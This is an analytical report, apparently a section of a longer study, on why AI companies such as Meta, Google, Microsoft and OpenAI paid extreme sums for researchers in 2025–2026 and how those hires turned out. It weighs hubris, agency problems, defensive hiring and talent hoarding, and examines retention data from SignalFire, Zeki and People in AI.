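Zuckerberg did much of Meta's recruiting himself. He sent emails and WhatsApp messages to hundreds of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, according to OODA Loop's *Zuckerberg Leads AI Recruitment Blitz Armed With $100 Million Pay Packages*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly forming an 'AI Superintelligence' team* reports that he kept a personal list of candidates and discussed them with senior colleagues in a WhatsApp group called "Recruiting Party". He also invited candidates to lunch and dinner at his homes, reportedly in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto, according to Goldman (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*. He argued that Meta's advertising business could pay for tens of billions of dollars of AI development, while rivals had to raise the money first.

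*Meta Pursues AI Talent With Quick Offers, Emails From Zuckerberg*, by Huang and Victor, describes an earlier round of recruiting in which Zuckerberg personally emailed researchers at Google DeepMind. Meta made some offers without interviewing the candidates, so it either already knew their work well or cared more about hiring quickly than about vetting them.

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new organisation for all of the company's AI work. His memo to staff said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, was "coming into sight" and would begin "a new era for humanity". He said he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way" (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*). Superintelligence has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to put a value on reaching it first.

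The memo called Alexandr Wang, the new chief AI officer, "the most impressive founder of his generation". Zuckerberg and Wang later explained on a podcast hosted by John Collison how they set up the lab. Collison's brother and Stripe co-founder, Patrick, sits on Meta's board. According to Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, a 44-minute phone call and a memo did much to win Zuckerberg's trust. The decision also rested on the several years the two men had worked together.

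Zuckerberg also knew Nat Friedman, who was to run AI products and applied research with Wang. Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, had spent a year on an advisory group at Meta and was a longtime investor in Wang's company, Scale AI. The investor Heavybit argues on its blog that Meta bought into NFDG, the investment firm of Friedman and Daniel Gross, because it wanted the two men and had no interest in making money from the firm's portfolio.

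Zuckerberg's personal involvement shows how much he cared about the project, but not that he overpaid. A chief executive might also phone candidates personally after calculating that a small team would determine the return on $70 billion of yearly capital spending. Zuckerberg had long known the leaders he chose, which could have biased him in their favour but also gave him better information about them than a stranger would have had.

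### Who could have stopped him

Even if most of Meta's other shareholders objected to the hiring, they could not prevent it. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one. He held 60.8% of the votes in April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), but only about 13.5% of the shares.

In May 2026, Meta shareholders rejected a proposal to give every share one vote, by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The newsletter post *Meta AGM Results* assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal and calculates that 85.2% of the remaining votes supported it. By the same method, 79.4% of the votes other than his supported his re-election as a director. Other investors apparently wanted the power to overrule him, but most still wanted him on the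 board.

### Hubris and other people's money

Economic research on executives who overpay has mainly concerned takeovers. Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, proposed that many bids happen because executives trust their own mistaken valuations over the market's. Potential buyers who value a company below its market price don't bid, so the bids come from those who value it more highly, often by mistake. This is a form of the winner's curse, and executives show hubris when they fail to allow for it.

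Researchers have no stock market price, so the closest equivalent is what other employers will pay. Kwok argues on Kwokchain that this market prices talent very inefficiently and that Zuckerberg was taking advantage of this. If so, an offer of ten times someone's current pay could be a bargain. But it could also be the kind of error Roll had in mind, and the size of the offer alone isn't enough to tell which.

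Executives can also overpay knowingly. Shareholders own the company, but managers decide how to spend its money and may use it for their own ends, which economists call the agency problem. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny list overpaying employees among the practices by which managers reduce a company's value, along with excessive growth and lavish perks. The economist Michael Jensen thought the danger was greatest in companies with more cash than they could profitably invest. *The Value of Corporate Takeovers* (1991) summarises his argument that managers often spend the excess on unprofitable ventures instead of returning it to shareholders. The usual remedy is for someone to buy the company and replace its managers, but nobody can do this to Meta without Zuckerberg's consent.

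In mid-2025 Meta seemed prone to overspending on its chief executive's ambitions, because it had a controlling founder and an advertising business that brought in more than $40 billion a quarter. But Mark Zuckerberg also had much more of his own money at stake than most chief executives. If Meta paid $250 million for a researcher worth $150 million to the company, his share of the $100 million loss would be about $13.5 million, whereas a chief executive with 0.1% of the shares would lose $100,000. He receives a $1 salary and no bonus or new shares, so he has little to gain financially from making Meta bigger unless it also becomes more valuable. Still, someone with a stake worth around $200 billion might happily give up $13.5 million for a better chance of leading in AI.

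Both theories predict that a company's share price will fall when it announces an overpriced deal. Early takeover studies had mixed results. Graphic Online, a Ghanaian newspaper, lists two that found the buyer's value fell, one that found it fell slightly and one that found it rose.

If Jensen is right, spending should fall when the cash runs out, but an overconfident executive will try to raise more money. In the third quarter of 2026 Meta's free cash flow turned negative, partly because of legal settlements, while its capital spending was nearly double that of a year earlier. Meta planned to raise cash by selling a new class of non-voting shares, which would also protect Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). This looks more like conviction than careless use of spare cash, though the conviction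 could be overconfidence or sound judgement.

### Hiring to keep someone from a rival

This motive, known as defensive hiring, can justify paying more than the recruit's work is worth.

Suppose a researcher would earn Company A an extra $40 million a year. If Company B hires the researcher instead, B gains $60 million a year and A loses $30 million a year in business to B. B would therefore pay up to $60 million a year. To outbid B, A has to pay slightly more than that, so it loses about $20 million a year on the hire. This still leaves A about $10 million a year better off than if B hired the researcher. Over four years, A pays about $240 million for work worth $160 million. A would pay up to $70 million a year, which is the $40 million the researcher would earn it plus the $30 million it would otherwise lose.

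This works only if B can't find a good substitute. If B could hire someone else who would do 90% as much damage to A, keeping the first researcher away would save A only $3 million a year, and A's limit would fall to $43 million. The defensive motive is strongest for people with very rare knowledge and makes much less sense if, as Altman believes, thousands of others could do the same work.

The protection also ends when the researcher leaves. Ng and Stuart, in research cited by Bar-Isaac and colleagues, found that employees who joined technology companies through acquisitions stayed 1.75 years, compared with 3.1 years for similar people hired directly. If A pays a large sum up front and the researcher joins B after 1.75 years, A has only delayed its loss.

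Defensive motives are plausible in several of this report's cases. OpenAI was defending itself when it matched some of Meta's offers, and Google's deal with Windsurf kept the founders from joining OpenAI. However, the buyers generally gave their recruits important work, such as Meta's next models and Google's coding agents, so they weren't hiring people purely to keep them idle. They could still have paid part of the price for defensive reasons.

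### Talent hoarding and control over pay

A company may hire a team only because a rival wants it. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, show this with a model of two competing companies and a startup in an unrelated market. Buying the startup removes no competitor and may look unprofitable on its own, but one company may still buy it, mainly to keep its staff from the other. This "talent hoarding" can put people where they are less productive, leave consumers worse off and make the recruits' jobs less secure.

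The model seems to fit AI well, because a few large companies compete for the same people and watch one another closely. But it describes what could happen in theory and doesn't measure how much of any real price was defensive. Some lawyers also argue, according to Pittock, that hoarding is inefficient but not anticompetitive, because workers, unlike factories, can leave for another company.

The theory of acquihires by Bar-Isaac and colleagues, which concerns power over wages, makes a very different prediction about pay. Suppose an engineer would produce $10 million of value at a large company and $8 million at a startup, and values the pleasure of working at the startup at $1 million. To hire the engineer directly, the large company must pay $9 million, enough to outbid the startup and make up for the lost pleasure. If it buys the startup instead, and the engineer then has no better option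 than a wage of $1 million, it pays the engineer that wage and gives the investors $7 million, the profit they would have made by keeping the startup going. The company spends $8 million in all, saving $1 million, while the engineer gets $1 million instead of $9 million.

Talent hoarding fits AI deals better than this motive does. If this motive were the main reason for the deals, the recruits should have ended up with modest pay, but the staff Microsoft hired from Inflection were apparently to receive at least $350 million, an average of at least $5 million each. Bar-Isaac and colleagues also expect the motive to weaken when other companies could buy the startup, whereas in the talent-hoarding model a rival buyer is the reason for the purchase.

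### The case that the bids were rational

A founder with secure control can make investments that other managers would be afraid to make. Meta's board gives this as a reason for keeping the two classes of shares, and says studies have found no harm to performance from such structures. Zuckerberg's record is mixed. Facebook's purchase of Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 struck many people as extravagant and turned out to be a bargain. Reality Labs, which makes virtual reality headsets and smart glasses, accounted for 18% of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion, and has yet to make a profit.

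His emphasis on people was also long-standing. In 2010 he said, "We buy companies to get excellent people," as quoted by Bar-Isaac and colleagues.

High bids also make sense for a company that expects the winner in AI to take most of the market. Kwok writes that winning or losing will be worth trillions of dollars to large companies, which makes any payment "inconsequential if it can move the needle". Suppose Meta hires 40 researchers at $200 million each, $8 billion in total, and this raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. If winning is worth $1 trillion, that increase is worth $10 billion, $2 billion more than the team costs. If several companies can prosper and coming first is worth only $100 billion, the same increase is worth $1 billion, $7 billion less than the team costs.

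The weakness of this argument is that a large enough prize can justify almost any price. Nobody can check the one percentage point, and "in business, there can be lots of winners", as Goldfarb said in the report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Competition also erodes the benefit. If five companies with equal chances each spend $8 billion on researchers, their chances may still be equal after a combined $40 billion, even though each company acted sensibly given what the others were doing. The researchers' work might still speed up progress in AI as a whole.

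Zuckerberg's personality can't easily explain all of these deals, because several companies with very different leaders paid hundreds of millions or billions of dollars for teams. Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, paid about $650 million in the Inflection deal more than a year before Meta's campaign. Google and Nvidia later paid much more for other teams.

This reply is weaker for individual pay. Meta made all the largest reported offers to researchers, while Apple and Anthropic declined to match its pay. A single determined bidder can also raise prices for everyone else. OpenAI reconsidered its pay after Meta's offers, so pay increases at several companies don't show that each independently reached the same valuation.

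### Internal papers and share prices

Documents from before the hires would be the best evidence of Meta's motives. If Meta estimated what each researcher was worth and refused to go above that figure, that would suggest a calculated investment. Estimates of the damage a rival could do with the same person would suggest defensive hiring. If Meta kept raising its limit whenever a candidate hesitated, without learning anything new about the candidate's value, ambition would be the more likely explanation.

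No such valuation of a researcher at Meta is public. In its annual letter to shareholders, the board says it oversaw "investments in key talent", but it gives no figures and doesn't say whether it rejected any such investments. Meta discloses far more about how it pays its top executives. An outside consultant compares their pay with that at 15 other companies, and a committee of independent directors approves it. The proxy statement has nothing comparable for AI recruits, some of whom reportedly earn more than those executives.

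According to the podcast that Witman describes, Meta's chief financial officer had warned internally that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", and Zuckerberg went ahead anyway. The warning doesn't show what probability anyone gave to failure, or whether anyone compared a recruit's price with the expected benefit.

Share prices are also of limited help in judging whether a firm overpaid, because individual pay packages are too small to affect them noticeably. If Meta overpaid a researcher by $100 million, the loss would be less than 0.01% of the company's value. The $14.3 billion Scale AI deal was worth a little under 1%, so even a serious overpayment could be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily price movements.

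Investors have reacted more visibly to Meta's AI spending as a whole. The shareholders who proposed equal voting rights said that its market value fell by $214 billion in October 2025 because of alarm over "uncontrolled AI spending". They were arguing for a cause, but the fall fits the prediction of the overpayment theories. The fall probably had little to do with researchers' pay. Fifty packages of $200 million would cost $10 billion over several years, less than a twentieth of the lost value, and Meta was spending far more on data centres.

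A year later the market reacted in the opposite way, and Meta's shares rose by as much as 7% after its October 2026 results, even though Gerut reports that capital spending had nearly doubled and profit was almost 50% below expectations. Revenue had beaten expectations, and investors may have treated the legal costs behind the fall in profit as exceptional. They seem willing to accept very heavy AI spending when the rest of the business is growing quickly.

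Market-wide shifts in sentiment about AI make Meta's share price even harder to interpret. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang said superintelligence was arriving in the same week of November 2026 that the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost its entire gain for the year. The sale of non-voting shares may be more informative. Buyers would be giving Zuckerberg money with no say in how he spends it, so a steep discount to Meta's ordinary shares would suggest that they doubt his judgement or place a high value on a vote.

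## What became of the people and the models

The recruits' later careers are better evidence of whether they were worth the money than share prices are. By December 2026, several of the best-known had left the firms that hired them, some after less than a year.

### Noam Shazeer and Gemini

Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI brought Noam Shazeer back to the company in August 2024. He announced 22 months later, on 17 June 2026, that he was leaving for OpenAI. His stay was close to the 21-month average that Ng and Stuart found for people who joined technology companies through acquisitions.

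Sam Altman called Shazeer "one of the people I have most wanted to work with" (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). Ten months earlier, Altman had said that other companies were pursuing "a few shiny names" when many thousands of people could do the work. His hiring of Shazeer suggests that he also highly valued a famous name.

At Google, Shazeer was a technical co-lead of the Gemini models with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Gemini did well in those 22 months. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on LMArena in April 2025, and Apple chose Gemini as the basis for its own models in January 2026. But Shazeer had two co-leads, a large staff and one of the world's biggest computing budgets, so nobody outside Google can say how much of the success was due to him.

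Dean and Vinyals left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop with the senior researchers Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Google had then lost all three technical leads of its main models in about ten weeks. At the end of the year it was still one of the three companies with the strongest models, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. This suggests that Gemini did not depend on any one of the three leads from month to month, although a model released soon after a researcher leaves still contains much of that person's work.

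Character.AI did worse than either Shazeer or Google. It filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, and Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for part of its remaining technology licences, according to 宁, who cites court papers, Forbes and Reuters. That is less than 1% of what Google paid two years earlier. The low bid fits the view that Google paid mainly for people, but models lose value quickly, so it is weak evidence of what the technology was worth in 2024.

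### Meta's recruits and the Muse models

Andrew Tulloch, who had reportedly turned down as much as $1.5 billion before joining Meta on undisclosed terms, left after about eleven months. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source, who said he had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse family of open-source models and a new AI assistant. Meta announced them on 8 September 2026, and news of his departure broke the next day. His reasons for leaving are unknown. Jiahui Yu, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI in 2025, had left in August. Axios reported that month that several of Meta's prized recruits had left quickly, some for OpenAI.

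Researchers were also still joining Meta. Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 for the startup Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and started at Meta in the last week of August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Within about two weeks, Meta had gained Metz and lost Tulloch, his fellow co-founder at Thinking Machines. Metz was to report to Alexandr Wang, who still headed Meta's AI work and whose arrival had cost the company about $14 billion.

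The recruits who left had stayed long enough to help build a new model. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, a year after the disappointing Llama 4 and about nine months after Zuckerberg announced the new laboratory. Fried notes that other models followed over the summer. Zuckerberg had hoped to reach the frontier by then. Meta was much closer to it, but was still behind the three leaders at the end of 2026.

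It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the recruits, because Meta was also buying far more compute. It expected its capital spending to double in 2026 and planned to spend more than $600 billion on AI in the United States over three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

To illustrate how the credit might be divided, suppose a new model performs as if Meta had trained it by the old methods with six times as much compute. If Meta actually used four times as much, better methods account for the remaining factor of 1.5. Meta would have acquired some of those methods anyway, through its existing staff, published papers and rivals' models. If those methods alone would have given a factor of 1.2, the recruits made Meta's compute 1.25 times as productive as it would have been without them.

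That 25% gain would be worth $1.25 billion a year if Meta spent $5 billion a year on research compute, and $2.5 billion if it spent $10 billion. A team of 50 people paid $50 million a year each would cost $2.5 billion. Meta would then break even with the larger budget and lose $1.25 billion a year with the smaller one, before counting any revenue from better products. Meta has not published the real figures, so we can't tell from Muse's progress whether the recruits were worth the money.

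A recruit who leaves early can still be a good investment. The employer stops paying the researcher but can keep using any better training method they brought. If someone on $50 million a year leaves after eleven months and forfeits the rest, the employer has spent about $46 million. But the next employer gets whatever the researcher learned there. OpenAI may learn from Shazeer which experiments failed at Google, though he would still have to keep Google's trade secrets.

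### Virtue AI

One of Meta's smaller team hires failed within months. In late June 2026 Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, a security startup, to test and strengthen its AI safety measures, according to Andrew Hutchinson's *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (2026). By 2 October Meta was letting the Virtue employees go. According to Gold's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. Gold says they stayed four months, but it was little more than three.

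Virtue had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST, so other demanding organisations had trusted its expertise. If Stone's account is right, Meta misjudged how well the team would fit in, which an employer can hardly learn from a candidate's published work. Virtue's founders have not given their side. Meta released the team so soon that it could not have hired them mainly to keep them from competitors.

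### The teams from Inflection and Windsurf

Microsoft spread Mustafa Suleyman's shares over ten years, which gave him a reason to stay. The superintelligence team he set up at Microsoft in 2025 has become a serious competitor for researchers. Tom Hurd, founder of Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, told Nolan that Microsoft's and Meta's teams were taking part of Google DeepMind's share of hiring in Europe. Microsoft therefore gained a recruiter as well as a product manager when it hired Suleyman from Inflection, although it needed the new contract with OpenAI before it could build such a team.

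In November 2025, within months of the Windsurf deal, Google released Antigravity, a coding tool built around AI agents, which Varun Mohan and his former Windsurf colleagues had helped to develop. The speed of the release supports Kevin Kwok's view that Google wanted people who could turn its models into products. It doesn't establish that the product was worth $2.4 billion, which would depend on how many customers Google gained because of it.

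### Who stays and who leaves

Three organisations have published figures on how well AI companies keep their staff. SignalFire (2025), by a venture capital firm that collects employment data, compares whole workforces. Zeki's analysis, which Nolan reports, covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles, counted research scientists joining and leaving Meta, and its figures come from 宁.

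| Data and date | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SignalFire, May 2025 | Share of all staff still there two years after joining | Anthropic 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67%, Meta 64% |
| Zeki, August 2026, reported by Nolan | Hires for each person who left in 2025 | Anthropic 22, OpenAI 5.7, Meta 3 |
| Zeki, August 2026, reported by Nolan | The same, for July to September 2026 | DeepMind about 2 |
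| People in AI, August 2026, reported by 宁 | Research scientists joining and leaving Meta in 12 months | 778 joined, 785 left |

SignalFire's percentages are the most widely quoted, but they are too old to use for judging Meta's hiring campaign. They cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire published them a month before the campaign began. The Meta figure also includes everyone from advertising sales to human resources, because LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI staff separately. The firm's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), did not update the ranking.

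SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. The OpenAI ratio comes from SignalFire's May 2025 report, although IT168, a Chinese technology site, attributes it to a report from February 2026. Company size may explain part of the imbalance. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and 2% of each company's engineers moved to the other every year, five would join Anthropic for every one who left for DeepMind.

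Zeki's ratios depend on growth as much as on retention. If two laboratories each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 a year, their researchers are equally likely to leave. But if one hires 2,000 people a year and the other hires 100, the first scores 20 and the second scores 1.

Anthropic's departure rate still looks low after allowing for this. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by 152% a year. With 22 hires for each departure, that growth implies about seven departures a year for every 100 people on staff at the start. People in AI puts the annual rate for Meta's research scientists at about 19%, the highest of the four leading laboratories it compared and about twice the 9% that SignalFire's 2026 report gives for engineers at 12 large technology companies.

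Some of the figures for Anthropic conflict, however. People in AI also finds net growth of about 150%, but says that nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's researchers joined in the past year. With 150% growth, 100 researchers become 250. If three-quarters of them are new, only about 63 of the original 100 remain, and about 37 have left or changed jobs within the company. Zeki's data imply only about seven departures. One firm may have missed some departures, or the two may define "researcher" differently. 宁 warns that the LinkedIn figures are self-reported and selected by keyword, so they allow only rough comparisons.

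The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for only 0.8 years. 宁 points out that this mostly reflects rapid hiring. It also means that many researchers have had little time to become dissatisfied and have large blocks of unvested shares.

Meta's loss of 785 research scientists has more than one possible explanation. The count implies a pool of about 4,100, while Zuckerberg wanted an elite group of only about 50. Even if all 50 had left, they would have made up only 6% of the departures, so the figures cannot show whether people with huge packages stayed longer than their colleagues. They do show that Meta's spending on a few stars did not increase its total number of research scientists.

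Many of the departures may have had nothing to do with pay. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) describes an engineering culture that worked well for two decades, then fell apart from about April 2026, when managers began ordering engineers to label training data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports open discontent in a unit of 6,500 people and says even Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". This upheaval could help explain why Meta made three hires for each departure in 2025, according to Zeki, but fewer than one in the year to August 2026, according to People in AI. The two ratios are not strictly comparable because Zeki also counts engineers.

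DeepMind's decline began from a much stronger position. It made 12 hires for each departure in the spring of 2023 and about two in the summer of 2026. It made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% three years later. The paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, names 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company.

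But DeepMind was probably still gaining specialists in language models, though their share of the staff may have fallen. Zeki describes a "net loss" in this field because its specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. With two people joining for every one leaving, 100 departures would include about 19 of these specialists, and the 200 new hires would include about 31.

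### Money, mission and the work itself

Some moves were about money. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the January departures from Thinking Machines "have more to do with money than otherwise". Shares in a young startup are risky, while Google and Meta offered large awards that researchers could sometimes turn into cash within months. This report of fast vesting supports Lutz's account of Meta's packages over Bloomberg's, in which the shares vested over a longer period than usual.

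Fast vesting helps a company attract people but gives them less reason to stay. Under Matt Deitke's reported terms, a rival would at first have to beat up to $100 million for the coming year, but only about $50 million twelve months later. Spreading the same total evenly, at $62.5 million a year, would make the offer less attractive at first but harder to beat later.

Other researchers turned down more money. The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* describes an engineer at a startup that a leading AI company had recently bought. Meta's recruiters pursued the engineer for months, offering $1 million to $1.4 million a year. The engineer hesitated after hearing from friends that Meta expected people to work around the clock and perhaps to compromise their values.

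According to OODAloop, Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not happened to approach. Anthropic then grew faster than any other large laboratory in Zeki's data. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, even though Meta was known for its cash offers. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, was among those who joined Anthropic.

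Anthropic's staff did not give up much money by staying. Senior software engineers there earn a median of about $562,000 a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), and hundreds of early employees held shares worth more than $100 million by the time the company went public. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the chance to get shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a public offering was one reason for the departures. If a researcher turns down $100 million over four years from Meta to keep unvested shares worth $40 million, and the shares then triple, the researcher ends up $20 million better off, before counting any difference in salary. Someone who expected that could have stayed purely for the money, whatever they thought of the company's mission.

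A source told Axios that Amodei had expressed concern about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. 新智元 repeats a story from social media about an applicant who deleted all their online posts supporting open-source AI, rehearsed the argument that this kind of AI was a security risk, passed the interview about company values and got a job paying $1 million a year. The story may be untrue, but a company that pays this much will have trouble telling which candidates are sincere.

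OpenAI's staff also became rich without changing employers. According to 宁, more than 600 of them sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of roughly $11 million each, and 75 reached the $30 million individual limit. A sale like this removes one reason to leave, since staff no longer have to join a public company to get cash, but it also makes leaving easier, because someone with $30 million can afford to follow other interests.

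DeepMind is the best evidence for the view that researchers also care about the work itself. In the years SignalFire covered, DeepMind kept staff almost as well as Anthropic did, although its parent company's shares had long been public and were unlikely to multiply in value as a startup's might. Researchers had come for open-ended science. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former engineer told Nolan, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." In 2025 DeepMind also tightened its publishing rules, delaying some sensitive papers by six months.

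The timing does not prove that these changes drove people away. Rivals' offers and share prices were rising at the same time, and the staff Nolan interviewed also mentioned low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. But money alone would not explain why researchers complained about the type of work they were doing.

Access to compute is not enough to keep people, because DeepMind has as much as almost anyone and still loses researchers. Researchers told Axios that they wanted compute, but also influence over what the company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. These are easier to get at a new company, if it can raise the money. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round.

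Colleagues also influence who leaves. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic, and the founders of Discovery Loop left Google together. Hurd has seen unusually many people leave to start companies and bring friends with them. A company that loses one leader may therefore also lose several people who had no outside offers before, so it is worth paying that leader more than their own work is worth.

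Mission can also be a reason to leave. In September 2026 Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind left for independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable AI systems, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

Anthropic's public offering will help separate these motives, because its employees can sell many more of their shares after the company reports its 2026 earnings. If many leave once they have sold, money was probably what kept them. If most stay although they never need to work again, the mission, the work and their colleagues must matter a lot to them.

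### How the explanations fare

The recruits' later moves fit the idea that experience with frontier models is scarce. OpenAI hired Metz twice, and Meta then hired him from OpenAI. Four co-founders left Thinking Machines within a year, and other laboratories quickly hired several of them. If good substitutes were plentiful, companies would have less reason to keep hiring the same people from one another. But each move also gives another company the recruit's knowledge, so knowledge of any particular method should become less scarce. The terms of most of the 2026 moves are not public, so it is impossible to check whether the price of hiring these researchers has started to fall.

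It is still uncertain whether large computing budgets justify the pay. Meta's models improved after it hired the researchers and bought the chips, which is consistent with the argument, but the chips alone might have produced the improvement. A company that hired a similar team without increasing its compute, or increased its compute without hiring such a team, would provide a clearer test.

Meta's record supports the capability-gap explanation fairly well. It was behind, hired people with the experience it lacked, and had new models within a year. Researchers were moving to Anthropic, which had some of the best models and refused to join the bidding. This helps to explain why Meta, which was behind, had to pay so much to attract them. Shazeer's move to OpenAI fits the capability-gap explanation less well, because OpenAI was already among the leaders.

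These outcomes count against the idea that buyers pay researchers extreme sums because they have a gap in enterprise sales. Shazeer worked on models, Mohan on coding tools and the Virtue team on safety. When OpenAI wanted to sell more to businesses in 2026, it hired people from that field, including Denise Dresser, a former chief executive of Slack, and Colleen Kapase, who had run Google Cloud's partner programme. It also put $150 million into a network of outside sellers and consultants, Haranas reports. SignalFire found that the leading AI laboratories now have about the same proportion of sales and marketing staff as large technology companies. The laboratories apparently built most of these teams through ordinary hiring.

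Character.AI's bankruptcy is weak evidence for the startup version of that explanation. The company could not support itself, as one would expect from Dempsey's account of startups in the wrong position, but it sold mainly to consumers and had lost its founders and much of its research team. It might have survived if they had stayed.

The evidence on executive ambition is mixed. Zuckerberg kept hiring famous researchers as earlier ones left, and Meta had seven fewer research scientists in August 2026 than a year earlier. He may have wanted famous researchers at any price, or he may have deliberately chosen a small, strong team over a large one. Meta quickly dismissed the Virtue team, which suggests that it was at least willing to admit a mistake.

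Shazeer's move to OpenAI makes defensive hiring look like a poor long-term investment. Google's deal kept him from OpenAI for 22 months, and he then joined it knowing how Google builds Gemini. The delay may still have been valuable, since he spent it improving Google's models at a critical time.

Character.AI's fate is relevant to whether regulators should care about these licensing deals. The deals escape merger review partly because the startup stays independent, but Character.AI stayed independent for only a little over two years before it went bankrupt. The recruits' later careers cannot show whether companies chose licences to avoid review.
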